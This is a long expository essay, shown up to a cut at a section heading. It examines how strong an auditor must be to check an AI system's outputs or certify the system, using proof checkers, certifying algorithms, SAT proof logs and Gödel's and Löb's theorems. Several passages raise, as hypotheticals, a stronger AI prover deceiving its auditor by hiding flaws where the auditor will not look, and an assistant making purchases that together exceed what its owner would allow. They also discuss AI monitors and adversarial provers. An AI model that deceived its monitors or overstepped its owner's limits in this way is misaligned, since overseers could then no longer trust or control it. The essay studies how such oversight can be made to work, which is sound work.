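# How strong an auditor must be to certify the reasoning of an AI system

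## What it can mean for an auditor to be stronger

An auditor is anything that accepts or rejects what another system produces. It may be a person who reads a report, a language model that grades another model's answers, or a fixed program that checks a mathematical proof line by line. The prover is the human or machine whose work the auditor judges, and it makes a claim and gives reasons for it. Both terms come from mathematics and computer science, where the claim is usually a theorem or the result of a calculation, but they apply equally well to an AI system that recommends a drug dose or writes a thousand lines of code. AI systems now do some work that the people responsible for them could not do themselves. Whether anyone can still audit that work seems to depend on whether an auditor must be stronger than the prover. The answer depends on what "stronger" means and what the auditor has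 to approve.

### Factoring 8051

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure he had time to try dividing by one candidate after another up to the square root of 8051, which is about 90. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

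Someone who receives that answer can check it with one multiplication, without the divisions or the trick. This check is a small audit. The prover claims that 8051 is not prime and offers the factors 83 and 97 as its reason. The auditor multiplies them, gets 8051 and accepts. If the prover offers 81 and 99 instead, the product is 8019 and the auditor rejects. The claim is still true, so a rejection shows that the reason is wrong but not necessarily that the claim is false.

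An auditor is sound if it does not accept false claims. The multiplying auditor is sound. Because 8053 is prime, no two smaller numbers multiply to give it, so no prover, however clever, can get the auditor to accept that 8053 is composite. An auditor is complete if it accepts true claims that come with adequate support. The multiplying auditor is also complete, at least for claims that a number is composite, since every composite number has a pair of factors for the prover to show. Soundness alone is trivial to get by rejecting everything, and completeness alone by accepting everything, so the difficulty is in having both.

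Many auditors have some chance of accepting a false claim. For instance, one that checks a long calculation at a few random points may miss a mistake. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines soundness error as the chance that a false claim passes even when the prover picks its strategy to deceive, and bounds this error below 2⁻²³, less than one in eight million, for six families of tasks.

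That condition about the prover's strategy matters a great deal. Suppose a hurried auditor compares only last digits. About 4 in 100 random pairs of numbers have a product that ends in 3, so random attempts to pass 8053 off as composite would succeed about 4% of the time. This false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that an auditor accepts, may look tolerable, but a prover who knows about the shortcut can offer 11 × 733, which is 8063, and succeed every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore examines whether earlier guarantees bound false acceptance for every prover strategy or only bound average error over some distribution of tasks. A guarantee can also cover some adversarial strategies but not all. In *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024), a paper about checking solutions written by language models, soundness means rejecting every wrong solution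 from adversarial provers of the same model class as the helpful one. This definition doesn't cover what a stronger adversary could get past the auditor.

### Provable and true

In mathematics, the prover's reasons can be a formal proof, which always belongs to some theory. A theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference for deriving further statements. A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that there must be a mechanical method for telling whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule, so there is also one for telling whether a given sequence is a proof. A checker is an auditor that tells this by running a fixed program, which applies stated rules to a formal proof.

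Deciding whether a statement has any proof at all is harder. A machine can list the proofs of a theory one after another, and it will reach a proof of the statement if there is one. If there is none, it goes on forever. For consistent theories that include a modest amount of arithmetic, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a statement has a proof.

The two theories that matter most below are Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA is the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover zero, the step from a number to the next one, addition, multiplication, and induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express, but a machine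 can routinely check whether a statement is one of them. ZFC has axioms about sets, which are more than enough to derive all ordinary mathematics.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters to an auditor because, in standard logic, every statement follows from such a contradiction. A checker for an inconsistent theory would give no protection against false claims, even if it applied the rules perfectly, because every false claim would have a valid proof.

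But a consistent theory can still be false. A theory of a clock with five hours, in which 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, proves that 3 + 4 = 2. The theory is consistent, because a real clock of this kind behaves that way, but it is false as a theory of the ordinary whole numbers. There are also true statements of arithmetic that even ZFC does not prove, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that ZFC is consistent). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these statements are not unprovable in an absolute sense, because anyone can add one as a new axiom, and the enlarged theory then proves it trivially. However, anyone can add a false statement in the same way.

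So provability, unlike truth, is always relative to a theory. If a bug-free checker for PA accepts a proof, then PA proves the statement. To conclude that the statement is true, one must also trust the axioms of PA, which the checker does nothing to justify. Hardly anyone objects to trusting PA, but the need for trust becomes a serious problem when the prover uses axioms that the auditor does not already accept.

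### Axioms, computing power and competence

Logical strength is how much a theory proves. ZFC proves everything that PA proves about whole numbers, and much more. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). An auditor that reasons in ZFC is therefore logically stronger than a prover that reasons in PA, whatever machines they run on.

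Computational strength consists of time, memory and access to data. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of methods for checking other machines' calculations, describes a verifier that sends a program and an input to a prover, then accepts or rejects the result. The prover may handle computations that the verifier cannot, and it may hold data that the verifier never sees. The definition of an interactive proof in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) goes further, giving the prover unlimited time and space while requiring the verifier to finish in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

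Factoring is a simple example of how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. Pomerance mentions a 129-digit number that, by one published estimate, would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. His own algorithm, the quadratic sieve, was used to factor it in 1994. A patient person could check the factors with pencil and paper in a day.

Competence is knowledge and skill at the task, and the contest problem shows how it differs from computing power. The young Pomerance had enough computing power to factor 8051. By his own account, he could have done all the divisions in five minutes, but he didn't think of looking at 90². A pupil who was slower at arithmetic but saw the difference of squares would have beaten him. Competence is often what matters for auditors that work by judgement, such as people and language models. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model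 verifying arguments near the limit of its knowledge of a field may reject good ones or miss bad ones.

An auditor is often stronger in one of these senses and weaker in another. Suppose a laptop runs a proof checker for ZFC, and an AI system in a data centre writes proofs in PA. The laptop has the stronger axioms, and it can read the proofs after a routine translation that turns every theorem of PA into a theorem of ZFC. But it has a minute fraction of the data centre's computing power, and it has no competence in the sense of being able to suggest a useful step in a proof. Neither is stronger overall, and the laptop can check the proofs anyway. In other cases the comparison doesn't involve axioms at all. An experienced bridge engineer reviewing the output of a simulation program could not repeat the calculation in a lifetime, but may see at a glance that the program has the wrong soil under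 the foundations.

### One output or the whole system

Suppose a company sells a program that factors numbers. A customer might want to know that the factors on the screen are right, or that the program never displays wrong factors, whatever the input. These two checks can differ enormously in difficulty.

Checking a program's factorization of a number takes only multiplication. The checker does not need to know how the program works, and the program does not have to be any good. Pomerance remarks that people who factor numbers get by quite nicely without a theorem that their method works in general, because anyone can easily check a factor once the method has produced it. The same holds for formal proofs. *Certainty of formal proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that if a program that helps to construct proofs exports each finished proof to a separate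 and much simpler checker, the program can have any number of bugs without affecting how certain the checked proofs are. Cook applies this to AI in *Automation and Validation*, saying that a system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10%.

Certifying the system is a claim about every input it will ever receive, including inputs chosen to break it. No number of correct factorisations can establish that claim. There are also general results against such certification. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether the agent has general intelligence by reading its description. This holds under the paper's own precise definition of general intelligence, provided that some agents have it and others lack it. The argument depends on the property being about what an agent does rather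 than how its code looks, so similar arguments apply to many other properties, such as never giving a wrong answer.

The result applies only to a certifier that must give the right verdict on every possible agent. An auditor can still certify one particular system, especially one designed to make the proof easy, and can reject every system it cannot understand. Rejecting those systems gives up completeness but keeps soundness, which is the right trade for many purposes. In the factoring case, designers can make a program easy to certify simply by having it multiply the factors and check the product before displaying them. The program then never shows wrong factors, however bad its search is, although it may often show nothing.

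That device works only where each output comes with a check and passing the check is all anyone wants. An assistant may make two hundred purchases that are each unobjectionable but together spend the money in a way its owner would have forbidden. People who worry about cases like this want the system itself certified, and they are right that approving individual outputs, however many, doesn't certify the system.

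Much disagreement about auditing comes from confusing two jobs, checking a system's outputs and vouching for the system itself. One person says that a small program can check any formal proof an AI system will ever write, and another replies that no system can vouch for a stronger one. These claims only seem to contradict each other, because the first is about outputs and the second is about systems. The first person is also thinking of computing power, while the second probably means logical strength.

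### The argument and the reply

The case for a stronger auditor usually starts from doubt that a weaker mind could judge a stronger one. The stronger mind has all the weaker one's knowledge and more, so it can predict where the auditor will look and, if it is trying to deceive, put the flaw somewhere else. Even if the prover is honest, an auditor who does not know a field does not know which questions to ask in it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind the nonprofit LawZero, holds a view of this kind. He wants a second AI system to estimate how likely an autonomous agent's actions are to cause harm and to block the risky ones. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), he insists that an effective safeguard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors.

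The usual reply is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Cook claims only that checking *often* takes far less computation, and he points to problems that have certificates, which are pieces of evidence that let anyone confirm an answer with a small part of the effort it took to find. The factors of 8051 are a certificate in this sense, and so is a formal proof.

Neither the argument nor the reply is right as it stands. If the argument held for every kind of strength, nobody could check that 83 × 97 = 8051 without being able to factor 8051, which is absurd. Its defenders therefore need to say which kind of strength the auditor needs, and for which job. The reply assumes that the prover hands over something to check. Without that, checking can be far harder than making. Anyone with a computer can quickly pick two large primes and multiply them, but there is no known quick way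 for someone who sees only the product to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy once the maker shows the two primes. For some claims, though, it is unclear what the prover could show. A prover that reports a flaw in line 212 tells the auditor where to look, but one that reports no flaw anywhere may have only its assurance that it has looked, which the auditor can't check.

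## How a small checker certifies a single result

A prover that reports that no flaw exists can still give its auditor something to check if it can state the report mathematically and prove it. A formal proof can show that something does not exist, or that a rule holds for every number in an infinite set, and a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

### A proof in five lines

PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2. In PA, S means "the next number after", so 1 is written S0 and 2 is written SS0. Two axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y).

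| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For all x and y, x + Sy = S(x + y) | Axiom |
| 2 | S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) | Line 1, with S0 for x and 0 for y |
| 3 | For all x, x + 0 = x | Axiom |
| 4 | S0 + 0 = S0 | Line 3, with S0 for x |
| 5 | S0 + S0 = SS0 | Line 2, replacing S0 + 0 by S0, which line 4 allows |

The whole table, reasons included, is the proof object. Line 1 is labelled an axiom, so the checker compares it symbol by symbol with its list of axioms and finds a match. Line 2 is listed as following from line 1 by the rule that whatever holds for all numbers holds for any particular one. The checker takes line 1, removes "for all x and y", writes S0 for every x and 0 for every y, and compares the result with line 2. It checks lines 3 and 4 the same way. For line 5, it finds S0 + 0 inside line 2, replaces it with S0, and compares the result with line 5. Finally, it confirms that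 line 5 is the sentence the prover set out to prove, and accepts the proof.

The final step, comparing the proved formula with the original goal, is easy to forget. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a program that teaches students to write proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). The program stores the original goal separately from the proof attempt, because a faulty prover could otherwise present a valid proof of an easier formula.

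Suppose a prover tries to show 1 + 1 = 1. It changes line 4 to S0 + 0 = 0 and keeps the same reason. Line 5 then becomes S0 + S0 = S0, which follows from line 2 and the new line 4. But when the checker reaches line 4, it writes S0 for x in line 3 and gets S0 + 0 = S0. The prover's line has 0 on the right instead of S0, so the checker rejects the proof. The checker doesn't test whether 1 + 0 = 0 is true. It would also reject a true line 4 if the reason cited line 1 instead of line 3.

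Some rules need more care. "For every x there is a y different from x" is true of whole numbers, but substituting y for x gives "there is a y different from y", which is false. A checker has to prevent such name clashes, and for a proof by induction it has to check both the case of 0 and the step from each number to the next. Even so, Peano Lab's whole checker is 234 lines of Python.

### Why the checker needs almost no logical strength

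The checker copied, substituted and compared text, but never added anything. These operations take longer when there is more text, so the time needed for a check depends on the length of the written proof. That time can grow somewhat faster than the length, depending on the format, but for rules like these it stays within a fixed power of the length.

The checker works the same way whatever the axioms are about. To turn a checker for PA into one for ZFC, a programmer mostly has to replace the list of axioms. Some set theorists also add large-cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove they exist. These axioms greatly increase what the theory proves, but adding one to the checker only means adding a sentence to its list. The program matches that sentence in the same way it matches x + 0 = x.

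The same is true if the auditor is a theory rather than a program. To prove his incompleteness theorem, Gödel had to define a proof checker inside his own logic, which took 43 auxiliary definitions (Davis 2007, *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*). Once proofs are coded as numbers, checking one is a calculation with particular numbers. A theory far weaker than PA, with no induction, can carry out any such calculation that terminates. It can therefore prove, for any particular valid proof from ZFC with large cardinals, that the proof is valid. It can do this even though it cannot prove most of the theorems these proofs establish, or that the axioms are consistent.

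So an auditor checking a single formal proof can be weaker than the prover in logical strength by any amount.

### What an acceptance establishes

When a working checker accepts a proof, it establishes that a particular theory proves a particular sentence. Whether the sentence is true depends on the theory's axioms, whether they are those of PA or large cardinal axioms. Even people who doubt the axioms no longer have to look for errors in the proof and only need to question the axioms. Everyone who relies on the result also has to trust that the checker has no bugs and that the formal sentence means what its readers take it to mean. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) treats this last point as a separate question, "What theorem is it?", which no machine can answer because it requires comparing a formal sentence with an informal meaning.

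### A small trusted part and an unlimited search

The result of checking a proof doesn't depend on how the prover found it. Designers of proof assistants, programs that help people write formal proofs, have relied on this since N. G. de Bruijn's Automath project in the late 1960s. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small independent program can check its proofs. A proof may fill several megabytes, but the checking program can be short enough for a mathematician to read, and anyone who distrusts it can write their own.

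A user of a proof assistant usually types a script of instructions, called tactics, such as "simplify" or "try induction". The assistant runs these tactics to search for the low-level proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, stresses that a checker of de Bruijn's kind ignores the script. A tactic can even be a neural network that is wrong most of the time, because the worst it can do is fail to produce a proof that passes the checker.

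Storing every step takes memory, though, and in 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant at Stanford ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner found a way to avoid storing the steps. The programming language has a special data type for theorems, and only the functions that apply the logic's rules, starting from the axioms, can create a value of this type. However long or strange a tactic is, it can produce a theorem only by calling those functions, which perform each step correctly without recording it. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon's comparison with a lecturer who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room on a small blackboard. The functions that apply the rules form the *kernel*, the part on which every acceptance depends.

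The LCF architecture leaves no proof for a second program to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel or rerun the whole script on another copy of the system. Paulson seems not to mind much, and he notes that Coq users, who do keep their proofs, have plenty of tricks for making them smaller. But the difference matters a lot to an auditor who receives a result from a stranger's machine. The auditor can check a stored proof without trusting that machine at all, but has only the stranger's word that the kernel accepted a result.

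Either design works only if the trusted part is small and makes the final decision to accept or reject a result. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, who helped write the prover NQTHM, that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them instead. Peano Lab describes a different failure in a sibling program, Lambda Lab. A 2026 audit found that Lambda Lab could report a finished proof of a formula called Peirce's law without having one. Four defects combined to cause this, but the basic mistake was to treat the search program's own report of success as final.

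### The same idea outside mathematics

Most programs return only an answer. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a certificate, usually called a witness, for each answer. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of colouring a network with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour.

Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms so that no two who quarrel share a room, and a program determines whether this is possible. If it is, the witness is a list of who goes where, and the host checks each quarrelling pair. If it isn't, the witness is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom quarrels with the next. The rooms would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. The program can therefore give as short a witness for "impossible" as for "possible". Mehlhorn says that a simple change to the standard algorithm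 produces both witnesses, and that in 1995 he and Stefan Näher made the idea the design principle of LEDA, a large software library. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the same scheme to tools that verify software.

George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, from the 1990s, lets a computer check a program from a stranger before running it. The computer publishes a safety rule, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own block. The program's author sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The computer works out from the code itself which statement needs proving, and runs the program only if the proof establishes that statement. If somebody alters the code on the way, the statement changes and the old proof will usually no longer fit. If it does still fit, the altered code also obeys the rule. A valid proof shows that the program will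 never break the rule, but it doesn't establish anything else about the program or its author.

SAT solvers are the most demanding case. A SAT solver receives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values satisfies all of them. A checker can confirm a satisfying assignment by testing it against each condition. To support the answer that none exists, the solver logs its reasoning as a formal proof in a very simple logic.

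Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, give a small example with five conditions:

1. a or b
2. not-a or b
3. a or not-b
4. not-a or c
5. not-b or not-c

The first step in the log derives *a* from conditions 1 and 3. To check this step, the checker assumes *a* is false. Condition 1 then forces *b* to be true and condition 3 forces *b* to be false, so *a* must be true. The next steps derive *b* from *a* and condition 2, and *c* from *a* and condition 4. Condition 5 rules out *b* and *c* both being true, so no assignment satisfies all the conditions.

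The complete checker for such logs is 25 lines of Python. A version in C checked 280 logs from solver competitions in just over 14 minutes, while a leading checker took more than a day on the same problems in an older format. Logs in the older format record what the solver derived but not which earlier lines it used, so the checker has to search for them. The new format lists those lines in the right order. In this experiment, a modified copy of the older checker found them in advance. The auditor benefits because the search no longer happens in the part that needs to be trusted, but the total work did not fall a hundredfold.

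### Where checking stops being cheap

A short proof is quick to check, but a proof may not be short. Two results from SAT solvers show how long proofs can get.

The first concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that one can divide the whole numbers up to 7824 into two parts so that neither contains a triple, but that one can't do this for the numbers up to 7825. A computer can check the division of the first 7824 numbers in a second. The impossibility for 7825 follows from a fact about those divisions. In every successful division up to 7824, the numbers 5180 and 5865 are in one part, and 625 and 7800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7825, so 7825 can't go in either part. This explanation is short, but the log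 showing that it covers every successful division takes up almost 200 terabytes.

Finding the result took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking the log took about 16,000. The log is 200 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it in about 13,000 hours. An auditor who starts from that file needs about 29,000 hours, not much less than the solvers needed. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later repeated the check with a program they had proved correct. They report 508 processor-days of solving, 871 of converting the logs and 2,608 of checking, so checking took about five times as long as solving.

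The second result is about colouring whole numbers, starting from 1, so that no solution of a + b = c has all three numbers in one colour. With two colours, a person can find the limit in a few lines. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can be neither red (1 + 4) nor blue (2 + 3), so two colours are enough for the numbers up to 4 but not up to 5. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, proved that five colours are enough up to 160 but not up to 161. Solving the problem took just over 14 processor-years. The proof is more than two petabytes long, ten times the size of the Pythagorean proof in a comparable format. Writing it in the checker's format took 20.5 processor-years, and checking it took another 15.6.

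Heule concludes that highly trustworthy systems can now validate any result from a SAT solver, however large, with reasonable overhead. The overhead is reasonable for an auditor with a cluster, but checking a very large proof on a laptop would take years. The auditor of such a proof can still do without the solver's axioms and sophisticated techniques, especially the heuristics that made the search possible, but it needs about as much computing power as the solver or more.

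A short proof can also take a lot of computation to check. One proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map on a plane, has to confirm that 633 configurations have a certain property, which involves millions of cases. Barendregt and Wiedijk describe two ways to handle this in a proof assistant. The proof can spell out every step of the computation, which makes it enormous, or it can contain the single line "this program returns this value" and leave the checker to run the program. Many systems allow the second way, so the time needed to check a proof no longer depends only on its length. A line of thirty symbols can specify a computation that would take billions of years. A checker that runs programs also has to be somewhat larger than one that only compares symbols, but Barendregt and Wiedijk think this is justifiable because the basic steps of a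 computation are simple.

Some true claims may have no proof short enough for anyone to check. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that most experts do not expect every unsatisfiable list of conditions to have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. This conjecture, which is related to the P versus NP problem, concerns the worst cases, so the Pythagorean result could still have a three-page proof that nobody has thought of. Heule and colleagues ask whether it does, but they don't know.

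For other claims there is no such doubt. Take the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", which logicians can write in the language of arithmetic using Gödel's method. If PA had a proof that short, the sentence would be false and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves no falsehoods, the sentence is true. It does have a proof in PA, which rules out all the shorter candidates one by one, but any such proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, too many to fit into the observable universe. ZFC has a proof of manageable length, because it can prove that PA is consistent and then repeat the argument above. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. So although a checker needs hardly any logical strength to read a proof, the people who rely on it may have to accept stronger axioms to get a proof short enough to read.

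## Why vouching for a whole system takes an assumption beyond its own axioms

Each time a checker for Peano arithmetic (PA) accepts a proof, it establishes only that PA proves one more sentence. Even after a million accepted proofs, the next could end in 0 = 1 if PA is inconsistent. Anyone who wants to rely on all of PA's theorems, including those nobody has proved yet, needs a claim about PA itself. Such a claim can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, because Kurt Gödel's coding turns proofs into numbers. But theorems by Gödel and Martin Löb show that if PA is consistent, it can't prove the claims an auditor would most want. The same holds for every theory that meets a few modest conditions.

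### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a theory that has axioms a machine can recognise and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. For any sentence φ, let Prov(φ) be the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Con(T), the sentence that T is consistent, is then "not Prov(0 = 1)".

Both theorems rest on three properties of Prov, called the derivability conditions. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness* (Salehi, 2017) sets them out. In the second condition, φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ".

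1. If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
2. T proves that if Prov(φ → ψ) and Prov(φ), then Prov(ψ).
3. T proves that if Prov(φ), then Prov(Prov(φ)).

The first condition holds because checking a given proof is a calculation, which T can repeat. The second holds because joining a proof of φ to a proof of φ → ψ gives a proof of ψ. Proving the third requires carrying out the argument for the first inside T, which is technical enough that, according to Salehi, very few books print it. PA and ZFC meet all three.

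Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent T does not prove Con(T). Löb's theorem (1955) states that T proves φ whenever it proves "if Prov(φ), then φ".

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's. T refutes 0 = 1, so within T, the negation of a sentence is equivalent to the sentence implying 0 = 1. Con(T) is therefore equivalent to "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". If T proves Con(T), it also proves this implication. By Löb's theorem, with 0 = 1 in place of φ, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

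To prove Löb's theorem, suppose T proves "if Prov(φ), then φ". Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(G), then φ".

1. T proves that if Prov(G), then Prov(φ). The reason is that from a proof of G one gets a proof of "if Prov(G), then φ", and by condition 3 also a proof of Prov(G). Joining the two gives a proof of φ.
2. Combining this with the starting assumption, T proves that if Prov(G), then φ.
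3. Line 2 is the sentence to which G is equivalent, so T proves G.
4. By condition 1, T proves Prov(G), and with line 2 it proves φ.

The conditions matter, because a strange enough definition of "provable" avoids both theorems. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a contrived example in which a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and is not the sentence 0 = 1. T then immediately proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, but this is useless to an auditor because T could still prove 1 = 2. Even reasonable definitions need care. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) distinguishes the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof from the statement that no sentence has a proof together with its negation. The two are equivalent for the ordinary notion of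 proof but may not be for unusual ones.

### What T cannot supply

To certify everything T proves, an auditor needs "if Prov(φ), then φ" for every sentence φ. Together these sentences form the reflection principle for T. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, so arithmetic cannot express "everything T proves is true" as a single sentence, and the principle has to be an infinite list.

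By Löb's theorem, T proves "if Prov(φ), then φ" only when it also proves φ. T does not prove the implication for any other sentence, including those whose proof would be a disaster. The auditor therefore has to assume at least one statement that T does not prove.

For any particular number p, T does prove "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p codes such a proof, T proves φ by that very proof, and if it doesn't, T can establish this by calculation. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, traces the observation to Gödel. An auditor reasoning in T can therefore approve any single output that comes with a proof, but can't certify the whole system, because T doesn't prove the general statement that whatever has a proof is true.

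An auditor can add the reflection principle for T as a set of new axioms. The enlarged theory proves Con(T), but the same two theorems apply to it, so it can't prove its own consistency. To certify that theory too, the auditor would need a further assumption. In practice, most people find the first assumption easy to accept. Someone who believes that the axioms of PA are true, and that its rules lead from truths to truths, already believes that its theorems are true. The two theorems show that this belief doesn't follow from the axioms alone.

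### Stronger in one respect

A theory can prove T consistent without proving everything T proves, as in Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that PA is consistent. The common summary that only a strictly stronger theory can prove T consistent is therefore false if "strictly stronger" means proving everything T proves and more.

Gentzen's proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak and rather uncontroversial theory of calculation, plus one additional principle. The principle concerns expressions such as ω² + ω·3 + 7, where ω counts as larger than every whole number, ω² as larger than any multiple of ω, and so on. These expressions may contain towers of powers of any finite height, such as ω to the power ω to the power ω. The principle is that every sequence of ever-smaller expressions must end. From ω, for example, the first step down lands on some whole number, perhaps a million, and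 after that at most a million steps remain. Logicians write ε₀ for the limit of all these towers and call the principle induction up to ε₀.

Gentzen attached an expression of this kind to every proof in PA. He gave a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller expression. Repeating the procedure would produce an endless sequence of ever smaller expressions, which the principle rules out, so PA has no proof of a contradiction.

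Neither Gentzen's theory nor PA contains the other. Gentzen's theory has the additional principle only for properties that a calculation can check, and it doesn't prove ordinary induction for every property that PA covers. But it does prove Con(PA), which PA can't. Gentzen's theory is also stronger on a finer measure, based on whether one theory can be translated into the other. An auditor who uses it to certify PA therefore has to accept a principle that PA can't prove, but doesn't have to accept all of PA's axioms.

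A much simpler way to prove PA consistent is to add Con(PA) itself as an axiom to primitive recursive arithmetic. The resulting theory proves the consistency of PA in one line and still lacks most of PA's induction. This proof would not persuade anyone who doubted PA, whereas a person can at least think about Gentzen's principle separately from PA. Whether that principle is more believable than PA is a matter of judgement, and most mathematicians don't think PA needs its support. A few have doubted PA, however. Edward Nelson announced in 2011 that he had derived a contradiction in it, but withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found a fatal error.

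### When consistency is enough

An auditor rarely needs the whole reflection principle. How much is necessary depends on the form of the claim.

Suppose a calculation can check whether any given number has property P. If T is consistent and proves that every number has P, then every number does have P. Anton Freund gives the argument in a mailing-list post, which Artemov (2019) quotes and answers in *Provability of Consistency*. If some number, say 4,011, lacked P, a calculation would show this. T can carry out the same calculation, so T would prove that 4,011 lacks P. But T also proves that every number has P, so T would be inconsistent.

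The auditor must assume at least that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T would prove that every number is even. Gadsby notes that reflection and Con(T) are equivalent for claims of this form.

The Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, can be restated as such a claim. It concerns the points where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, but Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n, the sum of n's divisors is at most H + e^H × ln(H), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds. A computer can test any other number the same way.

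Suppose an AI system proves the Riemann Hypothesis from large-cardinal axioms, and a reader thinks those axioms are false because no such infinite sets exist. If the reader still grants that ZFC with these axioms is consistent, and a sound checker has accepted the proof, the reader should believe the Riemann Hypothesis.

### When it is not

A consistent theory can prove that a program halts when the program actually runs forever, so knowing that a theory is consistent is not enough to trust its proofs of halting. One example is PA + not-Con(PA), which adds to PA an axiom stating that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is the new theory. Otherwise PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The new theory proves that a program halts if it searches through all the proofs of PA and stops when it finds one of 0 = 1. But if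 PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the program runs forever.

The earlier argument breaks down because no calculation can refute a false claim of this kind, such as the claim that a program halts when it actually runs forever. Running the program longer shows only that it hasn't halted yet. By contrast, a false claim that every number has property P has a counterexample that somebody could find.

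Grobner explains how a consistent theory can prove that PA contains a contradiction even though no ordinary whole number codes one. Every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. Models of PA + not-Con(PA) contain the ordinary whole numbers and extra, "non-standard" ones that are larger than all of them. In these models, the "proof" of 0 = 1 has a non-standard number as its code, so it doesn't correspond to any proof that a person or machine could write down.

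The Collatz conjecture has a still more complex form. It concerns the sequence produced by starting from any positive whole number and repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence reaches 1 after 16 steps, and the conjecture is that it eventually reaches 1 from every start. A counterexample might be a number from which the sequence grows forever, and no finite calculation would reveal that. The conjecture is therefore that each of infinitely many calculations halts, and nobody has found an equivalent statement in the simpler form that the Riemann Hypothesis has. An auditor who receives a proof of the conjecture in T has to assume more than T's consistency. It is enough to assume that every program T proves to halt does halt.

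In some cases the auditor can avoid this by asking the prover for an explicit bound. For example, a calculation could check the claim "Every start n reaches 1 within 1,000 × n steps" for each n, so consistency would be enough again. This works whenever the prover can state a bound that a program can compute. Asking for a bound often makes sense for software anyway, since a program that eventually halts may still take too long to be useful.

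### Goodstein sequences

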